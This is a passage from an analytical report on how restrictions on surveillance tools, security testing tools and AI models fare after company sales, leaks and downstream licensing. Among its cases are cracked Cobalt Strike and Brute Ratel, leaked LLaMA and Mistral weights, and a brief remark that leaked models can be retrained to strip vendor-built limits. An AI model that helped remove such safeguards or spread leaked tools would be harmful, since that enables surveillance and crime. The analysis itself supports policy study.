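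| Case | Sale to first documented breach | Breach to response | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite in Serbia | 4 years 8 months from delivery | 1 year; 10 weeks from publication | Milanov and Amnesty International |
| Cellebrite in Russia | Unknown | Unknown; about 6 months from Mack's petition | Mack and Haaretz |
| NSO and WhatsApp | Unknown | About 6 years to the court's injunction | WhatsApp |
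| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Unknown; reported use began in 2022 | About 3 years; under 2 months from publication | Journalists |

The vendors seem to have acted far more reliably in response to publicity than to their own checks. But these are only the cases that became public. If a vendor detects misuse itself and quietly ends the contract, outsiders may never hear of it, and some of Cellebrite's 60 withdrawals could be such cases.

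The Serbian interval of four years and eight months is also a maximum, because Amnesty examined the phones of only about two dozen activists and journalists, most of whom had a recent reason to be suspicious.

### How common is misuse?

Vendors can reply that the known abuses are a tiny share of all use, and they may well be right, since most police work concerns ordinary crime. Cellebrite's parent company claims customers in more than 150 countries, while Citizen Lab lists reported abuses in ten countries and territories, with forensic confirmation in four.

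The known cases don't show how often approved customers depart from the approved uses, because an abuse is discovered only if the owner gets the phone back, suspects something and has a laboratory examine it while the traces survive. Pivovarov's phone stayed in official custody until 2023. He asked Citizen Lab to examine it in 2025, and the findings came out in June 2026, five years after the search. Amnesty's results don't give a rate either, because people who already suspected a search are far more likely than others to have had one.

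A small share of abusive uses can still affect many people. If 1 per cent of the Investigative Committee's 26,000 reported uses were abusive, that would be 260 cases.

A review that approves a country because it is a democracy may miss some customers there who go beyond the approved uses. Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026) reported in December that authorities across Europe were using Cellebrite's software, designed for "serious crimes", on activists, journalists and migrants, often without properly applying legal safeguards.

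To test the vendors' claim, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of extractions from the devices' logs and compare each with the police file. If the auditor checked 300 and found no breach, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size). The auditor would need to see the alleged offence and the target's identity as well as the warrant, because otherwise a search like Bjelić's would count as proper use. The customer would also have to be unable to delete log entries, because otherwise it could remove the searches it most wanted to hide.

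Vendors could publish simpler figures without seeing any customer's files: how many licences each country holds, how many complaints they have investigated and how many licences they have revoked. These figures would show whether a vendor that learns of a breach usually acts on it, though not how common misuse is. In Serbia's case, they would also show whether the ministry that Cellebrite apparently suspended in February was a customer again by April.

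## Do restrictions survive a sale of the company?

There is little evidence that a company's restrictions weaken after it is sold. What exists comes mainly from a spyware maker, a DNA database and an AI laboratory, and in these three cases no buyer openly dropped the rule when it took over. One might still expect restrictions to weaken, because the new owners control how strictly the company applies its rules, and a rule against selling to certain customers reduces the future profits they paid for.

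### What the buyer takes over

If someone buys the company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and its contracts continue. A police force that agreed to use a tool only against serious crime is still bound by that limit, and the vendor must still keep its own promises in the contract. If the buyer takes only assets, such as the software and the customer list, it takes on only the contracts that buyer and seller agree to transfer, and customers may have to consent.

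A contract that survives the sale gives outsiders little protection, because they can't enforce it and the vendor can waive it. A new owner who wants a looser rule may just stop asking customers questions. The owner also gets the right to amend the standard terms, and Flock's revision showed how much a company can change that way. If the owner waits a year or two to amend them, few people will connect the change with the sale.

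A public pledge is weaker still, because customers and the public generally can't sue to make the company keep it, whoever owns the shares. To bind the buyer, the sellers have to write the pledge into the sale agreement, and even then usually only the parties to the agreement can enforce it. The founders might have to sue a company that now employs them or still owes them part of the price, and they would struggle to show that the breach had cost them money. They will also have given up the votes they could have used to protect the pledge, so they may have to rely on persuasion.

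A third party with its own legal right doesn't depend on the founders to enforce a restriction. The WhatsApp injunction, for example, still bound NSO after its change of owner. Founders who want a promise to last could try to create a similar right in the sale agreement, such as by letting a named charity seek a court order if the buyer breaks the promise.

### Paragon's sale and the Italian scandal

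Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, sells Graphite, spyware that can read messages in encrypted apps on a target's phone. The company presented itself as more responsible than NSO and, according to Digital Watch's *US firm buys Israeli spyware company*, said its government customers met "enlightened democracy" standards. TechNadu's *Paragon Spyware Maker Confirms Selling to the US Government and Allied Nations* reports that Paragon's chairman, John Fleming, avoided questions about what "global democracies" meant, how the company enforced its rules and whether it had ever ended a contract over a violation. The standard was loose enough that a new owner could admit many more customers without changing it.

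AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm in Florida, completed its purchase of Paragon on 13 December 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company it controlled. Calcalist's *Spyware startup Paragon acquired for up to $900M by investment firm AE* put the price at $500 million, plus up to $400 million if Paragon met targets for growth and profit. Globes, another Israeli outlet, put the first payment at $450 million, with the same $900 million maximum, and said that 30 per cent of that payment would go to the five co-founders, as The Record noted. If the founders were due the same share of the rest, up to $135 million of their money depended on Paragon's growth, so the people with the most reason to defend the original standard also had a financial reason to accept more customers.

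Ynetnews reported in *Ehud Barak's spyware startup Paragon acquired for up to $900M* that after its sale, Paragon would remain an Israeli company under the rules of Israel's Defense Ministry, and its managers and staff would stay.

In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that someone had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite. Researchers later confirmed that Italian journalists and activists were among the targets. The sale had closed at most seven weeks before WhatsApp's disclosure, which left AE little time to approve new customers. Paragon had therefore almost certainly sold Graphite to the Italian agencies under its old owners. The scandal casts doubt on Paragon's original safeguards, but doesn't show that the sale weakened them.

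The Italian contract didn't break the pledge to sell only to democracies either, because Italy is one. The complaint was about whom an approved buyer had targeted, which the pledge didn't cover. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that Italy's parliamentary committee on intelligence found the surveillance of three activists lawful, but that the activists reject the justifications.

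Paragon's strongest known act of enforcement came after the sale. In June 2025 it told Haaretz that it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies because the authorities had declined its help to find out whether the tool had been used against a journalist (Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026)). If this account is accurate, Paragon gave up a government customer even under new ownership. But, like Cellebrite in Serbia, it acted only after others had made the targeting public.

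Paragon has been less helpful to Italian prosecutors. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reported that, more than a year into their investigation, the company was not answering the requests they had sent through Israel. A spyware company's managers could in principle be criminally liable no matter who owns the company. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the Predator spyware, of offences including illegal access to computer systems. Rijtano calls this the first conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are on hold pending appeal.

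### Paragon's contract with ICE

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024, three months before the sale of Paragon closed. In October, a week after the press reported the contract, the government ordered work to stop so it could check whether the contract complied with a 2023 executive order. That order bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. ICE revived the contract in August 2025, when Paragon had an American owner.

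EFF argued that the change of owner had let ICE get round the order. This is plausible, since American ownership may have eased some of the security concerns. But the order also covers the risk that a foreign government will misuse the spyware, and a vendor with foreign government customers can pose that risk whoever owns it. Donald Trump also took office five weeks after the sale closed, and his administration might have revived the contract even if Paragon had stayed in Israeli hands. The two changes came too close together for the dates to show which one mattered. As Access Now pointed out, the revival doesn't show that anyone completed the review.

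Paragon was willing to supply American agencies before the sale. It had the ICE contract, and Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) cites a 2022 New York Times report that the Drug Enforcement Administration had used Graphite. Selling to the United States was consistent with a pledge to sell to democracies. If a restriction failed, it was the government's limit on its own purchases.

The contract ended on 20 January 2026. In April, ICE's acting director acknowledged that he had approved a commercial spyware tool, but did not name it. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, but would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party. In a July letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Gary Peters, asked how often ICE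 had used Graphite and against whom, and wrote that committee staff had sought a briefing since December without a substantive response. 404 Media, a news site, sued for the contract and received a copy with almost everything blacked out.

Paragon's ownership is about to change again. REDLattice agreed in September 2026 to merge with Bold Eagle, a shell company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and expects to complete the deal around the end of the year. *REDLattice to Go Public Through Bold Eagle SPAC Merger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that some of the proceeds will go towards the last performance payment for Paragon. In *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026), Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said that disclosure rules and shareholder votes would give outsiders more influence over the company. She also thought the listing was a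 bad sign for efforts to limit the spread of spyware. Disclosure will probably give outsiders more influence than votes will, since AE will remain the largest shareholder.

### GEDmatch

GEDmatch is a website where people upload their DNA data to find relatives. Police can use it to find relatives of whoever left DNA at a crime scene, then work through family trees towards a suspect. In 2018 the public learned that investigators had used GEDmatch to identify a suspect in the Golden State Killer case, a series of murders and rapes in California. GEDmatch limited police searches to certain crimes and changed its terms several times under public pressure. In May 2019 it announced that police could search only the profiles of users who had opted in. According to EFF, few users did so.

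GEDmatch tightened its rules about seven months before Verogen, a Californian forensic genomics company, bought it in December 2019. The new rule did not stop an Orlando police officer from obtaining a warrant in the summer of 2019 to search the data of users who had not opted in. The sale caused neither the tighter rule nor this gap.

Verogen had a reason to loosen the rule, since it sold its services to crime laboratories. R Street Institute's *We're Entering a New Phase in Law Enforcement's Use of Consumer Genetic* pointed out that GEDmatch's terms had been easy to change even before the sale added a profit motive. But Verogen kept the opt-in and announced that the terms on using and disclosing people's data "will not change". It also promised to fight police search warrants, according to ABC News' *New owner of genealogy website GEDmatch vows to protect users from search* (2019). This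 counts modestly against the idea that a new owner immediately weakens the rules. The promise doesn't show that Verogen fought any warrants, and a company that challenges a warrant and loses has to comply.

Verogen also had a commercial reason to be careful. GEDmatch held more than 1.3 million profiles and was gaining up to 1,000 users a day, all of them volunteers who could delete their data. Frightening them away would have damaged the business Verogen had just bought. GEDmatch, though owned by a police supplier, had a stricter default than its rival FamilyTreeDNA, which had not been sold to a forensics company and automatically opted its customers in to police matching.

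The sale changed how users consented. DNAeXplained (2019), a genealogy blog, reported that users had to accept the terms before they could get back into their accounts, and that choosing "Decide Later" only returned them to the login page. Its writer read the terms several times and found nothing alarming. The Legal Genealogist's *DNA database bought by genomics firm linked to law enforcement* reported that GEDmatch would permanently delete the data of users covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, unless they gave authorisation within a year. These users probably had this extra safeguard because regulators can enforce the GDPR against whichever company holds the data.

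Verogen gave no duration for its assurance that the terms would not change, and it later became part of Qiagen, a much larger diagnostics company. By October 2025, GEDmatch's *Terms of Service* described a separate portal for police, GEDmatch PRO, run by Verogen. The portal makes police searches an established part of the business, so the owner has more to gain from expanding them than the site's founders did. It doesn't necessarily give police access to more people's data, and it could make their searches easier to monitor.

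### DeepMind

Paragon and GEDmatch already had their rules when they were sold, but DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, reportedly got one as a condition of its sale to Google in 2014. The founders reportedly secured a term that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The timing makes sense, because founders have the most bargaining power before they sign.

The parties have not published the condition, and how long it lasts could depend heavily on its wording. It might cover only what DeepMind had built by 2014, or also everything its researchers produced afterwards. Google has since merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and it's unclear whether the merged group's models would count as DeepMind's technology. If Google sold an army access to one of those models, it could argue that the condition didn't apply.

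Enforcement is equally uncertain. If only the sellers can enforce the condition, it depends on people who went to work for Google, and they could agree to waive it without telling anyone. When Google removed its published ban on AI weapons in 2025, outsiders could compare the old text with the new. They have no similar way to tell whether or when the DeepMind condition ended.

### What three cases can show

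Even if these three companies were a random sample, they would be too few to show how often buyers drop restrictions at the time of a sale. If 63 per cent of buyers did so, the chance that three in a row would keep the restrictions is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 per cent. The evidence is therefore only barely enough to make even a rate that high unlikely.

The sample isn't random either. All three companies were well known for their restrictions, which makes it embarrassing for a buyer to drop one openly. The buyer of an obscure company could delete a pledge without anyone noticing. Counting only what happens at the time of sale also misses slower changes, such as a new owner applying a vague customer standard more loosely each year.

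A better test would compare companies that were sold with similar ones that were not, over the same years. Amazon, Axon and Flock all narrowed or reinterpreted their limits without being sold, so a company that loosens its limits after a sale might have done so anyway. The test would also need to separate restrictions that only the company can enforce from those that an outsider, such as a court or regulator, can enforce. If ownership matters for the reasons given above, sales should weaken the first kind more often.

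## How quickly do restricted tools leak?

The time a restricted tool takes to leak varies a lot. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers, but it was on the open internet in about a week. Criminals seem to have needed a few years to get pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security. Unlike a company's new owner, someone with a leaked copy of its product doesn't take on the company's promises. That person has agreed to nothing, and the vendor may not know who they are.

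### How copies get out

Thieves can take the product from the vendor itself. Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware mostly to governments. On 5 July 2015 hackers put 400 gigabytes of its data online, according to EDRi's *Surveillance technology company Hacking Team hacked* (2015). This exposed about 80 per cent of the spyware's source code, according to CCDCOE's *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*. Anyone with a program's source code can change the program as well as run it. Customers usually receive only the finished program, so a theft from the vendor is potentially more damaging than a leak by a customer.

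Restricted tools also leak through customers. Shellter Elite helps security testers get their software past antivirus programs, and its vendor sells it only to companies it has vetted. In 2025 criminals used it to hide programs that steal personal data. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025) reports that the vendor traced the copy to a company that had recently bought licences. The vendor said the company had leaked it, while SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* describes it as stolen from the company.

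An insider can leak a restricted tool by selling it. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. CyberScoop named his employer as Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris.

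Many tools check for a valid licence before they run. But the check is part of the program that the customer holds, so a skilled programmer can make a copy that skips it, which is known as cracking. On 13 September 2022 someone uploaded a working copy of Brute Ratel, a rival to Cobalt Strike, to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files and lets researchers study them. A Russian-speaking group then removed the licence check, and the cracked copy spread through criminal forums, according to Thomas's *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*. Some criminals had reportedly already bought licences through fake American companies. Brute Ratel's developer, Chetan Nayak, could revoke those licences once he discovered the fraud, but this had no effect on cracked copies because they no longer checked for a licence.

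The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the product in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks it that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for 10 holders and more than 99 per cent for 500. A vendor with many customers can therefore expect a leak even if it vets them well.

### From restricted sale to first known leak

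| Product | Restricted distribution began | First known leak | Time to leak | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's spyware | Not established | July 2015 | Unknown | Theft from the vendor |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | Mid-2010s | Roughly 2 to 4 years | Pirated copies |
| Brute Ratel | December 2020 | September 2022 | 21 months | Upload of a working copy, then removal of the licence check |
| Shellter | February 2023 | Late April 2025 | 26 months | A customer's copy |
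| Trenchant's exploits | Not public | During three years of thefts | Unknown | Insider |
| Meta's LLaMA | February 2023 | March 2023 | About a week | Probably an approved recipient |
| A Mistral model | September 2023 at the earliest | January 2024 | At most 4 months | Employee of an early customer |

Cobalt Strike's leak date is the least certain. Britain's National Crime Agency dates the rise of pirated copies to the mid-2010s, but it also said in July 2024 that criminals had used such software "for over a decade", which would put the first use in 2014 or earlier. TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse* puts it in 2012, the year the tool came out. A much larger leak came in November 2020, when someone shared the source code of version 4.0 on GitHub.

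Brute Ratel first appeared in December 2020, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023), and a cracked copy appeared 21 months later. Criminals were already using the tool by then. Sophos, a security company, found it in a ransomware case in July 2022, 19 months after its first appearance.

For Shellter, the 26 months measure how long the vendor's vetting held. The company says it had had no such incident since launching an earlier product, Shellter Pro Plus, in February 2023. The leaked version itself, Elite 11.0, came out on 16 April 2025, and criminals were using it within about two weeks.

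A table like this lists only restricted tools that have leaked, so it can't show how likely a tool is to leak. It also leaves out leaks that nobody has noticed. A spy agency that obtains a rival's hacking tool has good reason to keep quiet about it, and Williams was able to steal from his employer for three years.

### How Cobalt Strike escaped

Security testers use Cobalt Strike to simulate what an attacker would do after getting into an organisation's network. They put a small program, called a beacon, on a machine in the network and send it instructions from a server they control. The organisation learns whether its staff and software would notice an intruder. A criminal can use the tool in the same way on a network without the owner's consent.

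Fortra, an American security company, bought Cobalt Strike in 2020. It vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls. Bob Erdman, who works in research and development at Fortra, told TechTarget that the licence allows lawful testing and forbids use by armies, police and intelligence agencies. NSO, by contrast, says it sells only to governments. Users of pirated copies of Cobalt Strike ignored all of Fortra's restrictions. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reported that ransomware gangs had used cracked copies, as had hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran.

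Legal versions of Fortra's Cobalt Strike come with training guides and videos, so a criminal who gets a copy needs little skill or money, according to the NCA. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and hijacked more than 80 per cent of its computer system. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

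Microsoft also linked more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations to ransomware families "associated with or deployed by" cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The attackers may not have used Cobalt Strike in every case, because a gang may change tools between attacks.

### Going after the servers

Fortra first made the product harder to crack and sent copyright notices to file-sharing sites and social networks to get the copies removed. Erdman compared the takedowns to whack-a-mole, because Fortra would get two Telegram channels closed and three Twitter feeds would appear with the same files.

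Microsoft then suggested going to court together. Copyright law let the companies bring a civil case, which Erdman said was much faster than a criminal one. They brought in Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about security threats, to show the judge that the piracy was harming hospitals and that the case was about more than unpaid licence fees. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York issued an order letting them disrupt the infrastructure behind the attacks.

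Beacons get their instructions from a server, which outsiders can often find on the internet. When one of the partners finds a Cobalt Strike server, Fortra checks whether it belongs to a licensed customer. If it doesn't, the partners send notices to the company hosting it until the server goes offline. They have also seized more than 200 domain names, which cuts infected machines off from the criminals.

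Police joined in during the last week of June 2024, when the NCA led an operation against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86 per cent) were offline. Unlike the companies, the police could also arrest people.

A criminal whose server goes offline still has the leaked software and can set up another server, so the partners have to keep going for as long as people want to use the old copies. Erdman expects that to take "many more years".

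### What the 80 per cent fall measures

In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The Record's headline, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, presented this as a fall in use. Erdman described the figure more exactly to TechTarget, as the fall in the number of systems that Fortra and its partners can observe each day. It doesn't measure how many copies criminals have stored or how many attacks they carry out.

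A daily count of servers depends on how many the criminals set up and on how long each one lasts:

servers online = new servers per week × weeks that each stays online

If criminals set up 100 servers a week and each lasts five weeks, about 500 will be online on any given day. If faster takedowns cut the lifetime to one week, the count drops to 100, a fall of 80 per cent, even though criminals are setting up just as many servers. Fortra says the average time from detection to takedown is now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. It does not give the earlier average, so it's hard to say how much of the actual fall comes from shorter lifetimes and how much from fewer new servers.

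Faster takedowns still help, because an intruder who loses a server after a few days has less time to do damage and has to pay for another. But harm could have fallen by much less than 80 per cent. Some criminals may have learned to hide their servers better. Erdman said most of the remaining traffic comes from a few countries and hosting companies that respond slowly or can ignore the notices. He also said similar tools were becoming more common as the pressure on Cobalt Strike grew.

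Criminals had alternatives to Cobalt Strike from the start. In *The Phantom Menace*, Sean Gallagher of Sophos compared detections of several attack tools, using data up to spring 2023. Cobalt Strike was common, but free, open-source tools such as Metasploit were detected more often. Removing every pirated copy of Cobalt Strike would therefore still have left criminals with usable tools, though perhaps less convenient ones.

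### Does a leak end the restriction?

After Brute Ratel leaked, Thomas expected ransomware gangs to use it for the foreseeable future. That was reasonable given what had happened with Cobalt Strike, but it doesn't seem to have come true in the following months. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Gallagher found fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel among Sophos customers, excluding security tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike.

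Gallagher suggested several reasons why Brute Ratel had become rare. The leaked copy was on VirusTotal, so security companies could study it as easily as criminals could and quickly learned to block it. Nayak's controls may have kept later versions from spreading in the same way. Criminals also complained about the interface, and they could get Cobalt Strike for free. But Sophos can only count what it detects on its own customers' machines, and Gallagher noted that skilled attackers may avoid using Brute Ratel where products like Sophos's are running. Well-resourced attackers still used the tool against chosen targets.

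Months after the leak, criminal sellers were asking up to $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, $1,000 more than Nayak charged. Anyone who could have passed his vetting would presumably have bought it from him, so at those prices the vetting still added about a third to the cost for everyone else.

Criminals kept using Cobalt Strike partly because it kept leaking. Version 4.7 had been on file-sharing sites since autumn 2022, and criminals were selling later versions. Controlling updates helps a vendor only if the updates stay with its customers. Criminals went on using the tool even though security companies had been working hard to detect it, which Thomas thought had made it less effective.

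The vendor also has to know which customer to cut off. Elastic, a security company, noticed suspicious activity on 18 June 2025, about seven weeks after criminals began using Shellter. It published its findings within two weeks of establishing that the tool was Shellter. Shellter's vendor could identify the customer whose copy had leaked only after Elastic published. The vendor had been about to release a new version that could evade even Elastic's detection, and that customer would have received it if the vendor had not postponed the launch for unrelated personal reasons. The vendor called this "sheer luck". It also accused Elastic of having known for months without telling it, but Elastic's dates contradict this.

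Hacking Team lost control of far more than one version of its technology. Its spokesman warned that terrorists and extortionists could now use the technology "at will" if they had the skill, according to Dissent (2015) in *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools*. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that criminals had added one of the leaked exploits (code that uses a flaw in other software to get into a device) to their own kits. By the end of October, less than four months after the breach, Hacking Team was offering its customers a new generation of tools, according to Paganini (2015) in *The surveillance firm Hacking Team is back stronger than before*. The company could restrict these new tools, but the old ones stayed in circulation.

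### Exploits that pass from hand to hand

Trenchant meant its software only for the US government and selected allies. Williams sold the eight components under written contracts that promised him further payments for "follow-on support". A stolen tool normally loses value without updates, as Cellebrite's old devices do, but a buyer with a paid insider at the vendor may keep getting updates until someone catches the insider. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026, and he admitted costing his employer $35 million.

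The broker, Operation Zero, resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury statement Hansen quotes in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The Treasury did not name the user.

A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna may also have leaked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracked it through three groups of users in a single year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. By the summer, suspected Russian spies had planted it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China used it on many fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit had moved between these groups, but it suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

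Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools*. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Rocky Cole, a founder of the phone security company iVerify, also thought the kit was very likely an American government tool. If they are right, one of the most tightly restricted products on the market reached ordinary thieves. But this does not show that Coruna contained anything Williams stole, and the kit could have leaked another way.

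Coruna was already old when Google found it. It worked on iPhones with software released between September 2019 and December 2023, and the criminals were using it almost two years after Apple fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024. An old exploit may be useless to a spy who needs to get into one particular phone, because the owner has installed the updates, but a thief who will steal from anyone can use it on people who haven't. As an exploit ages, it may become less dangerous to any one person and still have more victims, since governments have less reason to save it for important targets.

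### Leaked model weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights (the trained parameters) to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had sent copies to many people at once, and the calculation above suggests that vetting does little to prevent leaks in that case.

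Mistral, a French AI company, had shared its model with far fewer people. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded it to a public site. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He said the company had finished training that model on the day it released its first public one, in late September 2023, so no customer can have held it for much more than four months. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak. As with Shellter, tracing the customer may help protect the next version, but it doesn't remove the leaked copy from circulation.

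Most of the measures that weakened leaked security tools do not work on leaked model weights. An exploit stops working when Apple or Google fixes the flaw it depends on, but a language model doesn't depend on a flaw in another company's product. Investigators can find and take down the server that a Cobalt Strike beacon needs, whereas a model can run on a computer with no internet connection. Antivirus companies can learn to recognise a leaked tool on a victim's machine, but a leaked model never has to be on that machine, and text written with it may look much like any other text.

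People who have leaked weights can also improve them without waiting for the vendor. Within about a week of the LLaMA leak, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Other people can train a model further, including to remove limits that the vendor built in. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from using a leaked copy, but this obstacle shrinks as computers and software improve.

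A leaked model loses value when better ones come out. Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, less than five months after the leak, and anyone could download it under a licence with some conditions. Most people then had little reason to look for the leaked weights, because Llama 2 was better.

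## Do licence terms on downloadable AI models bind anyone?

Anyone could download Llama 2, but Meta's licence forbade uses such as harassment and crime. Many other developers attach similar restrictions to models they give away. Once people have a model on their own computers, the developer has no account to suspend, so it has to rely on users' good faith or go to court. Companies with lawyers probably take the terms seriously. But most people who build software on these models don't seem to pass the terms on, and the terms may not legally bind whoever gets the model next. Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that they knew of no developer that had gone to court over a forbidden use.

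### How the terms are meant to travel

A use-based licence depends on copyright. A program's author owns the copyright, so others need permission to copy the program. The licence gives that permission on conditions, and a user who breaks them loses it. Any further copying is then an infringement, even if the user got the program from a friend and never dealt with the author. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a US appeals court accepted in 2008 that authors can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence in this way.

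Some open-source licences, known as copyleft licences, require anyone who shares a modified program to share it on the same terms. Responsible AI Licenses use the same method to pass on a list of forbidden uses. If a laboratory releases a model under a licence that bans surveillance, a programmer who retrains the model on legal texts has to attach the ban to the new version, and a company that builds an app on that version has to pass the ban on to its customers. If everyone complies, the ban reaches people who have had no contact with the laboratory.

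These licences appealed to developers who wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. For *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) interviewed four people who had released well-known AI projects under such licences. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources for licensing. Without a ready-made licence, a small team often had to choose between releasing a model with no limits and not releasing it at all.

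The forbidden uses vary a lot between developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers, 12 of whom let people download their main models, and found 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned disinformation and 26 explicitly banned harassment, but only seven named surveillance and seven named weapons. A user could therefore build a surveillance system without breaking many of these policies, unless a more general clause covered it.

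### How many models carry such terms

Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets. McDuff and colleagues report that Responsible AI Licenses covered 1 per cent of the licensed models there in September 2022 and 24 per cent in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, because the popular Stable Diffusion was covered by one.

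The share then seems to have fallen. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Use-based licences covered 12.1 per cent of the licensed models, and ordinary open-source licences 61.5 per cent. The number of models under use-based licences still grew, from 41,700 to about 78,000, but the number under other licences grew much faster.

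Popular models show a similar split. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Terms | Share of the top 500 |
|---|---|
| Standard permissive licence, with no limits on use | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes forbidden uses | 17.8% |
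| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 3.4% |
| Other licences | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% |

The first row includes most of the Qwen models from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, which made up 19.2 per cent of the top 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' licences nor their documentation pages mention it. Most Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone broad rights to use and share the work and lists all the conditions for passing it on. Chae and colleagues argue that this legally rules out a further list of forbidden uses. Users could also say they never saw the policy, and US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. The policy therefore probably binds very few people who download Qwen.

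Someone who dislikes one model's licence terms can therefore usually find another model without them. A surveillance ban in Llama's licence does little to prevent surveillance if a permissively licensed model works just as well.

### Where the terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025) followed licences from training data to models and then to finished software. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. To link models to software, they searched Python programs on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They checked that each program loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories (project folders) that used 6,999 different models.

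Use-based terms almost never carried over from models to applications. When a model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4 per cent of the applications built on it had a licence of that kind. The equivalent share was 6.7 per cent for non-commercial licences, 25.3 per cent for copyleft licences and 91.9 per cent for permissive licences.

The audit also found that the application's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5 per cent. In nearly all of these, the model's licence contained restrictions and the application's did not. A switch from an AI-specific licence to a permissive one accounted for 84.9 per cent of the conflicts.

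The 35.5 per cent rate depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, the rate was 3.2 per cent, and under those of an earlier study it was 1.1 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues argue that older rules, designed for ordinary software, don't account for bans on particular uses. This is a fair point, but their result then rests mainly on one judgement, that putting a permissive label on an application built on a model with an AI-specific licence is a conflict. If such cases were not counted, the rate would fall to about 5 per cent.

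Later work by the same group and a separate study of how models descend from one another show more precisely where licence terms disappear. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and 320,065 links between a model and a version derived from it. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people met even the mild conditions of permissive licences, such as keeping the author's copyright notice.

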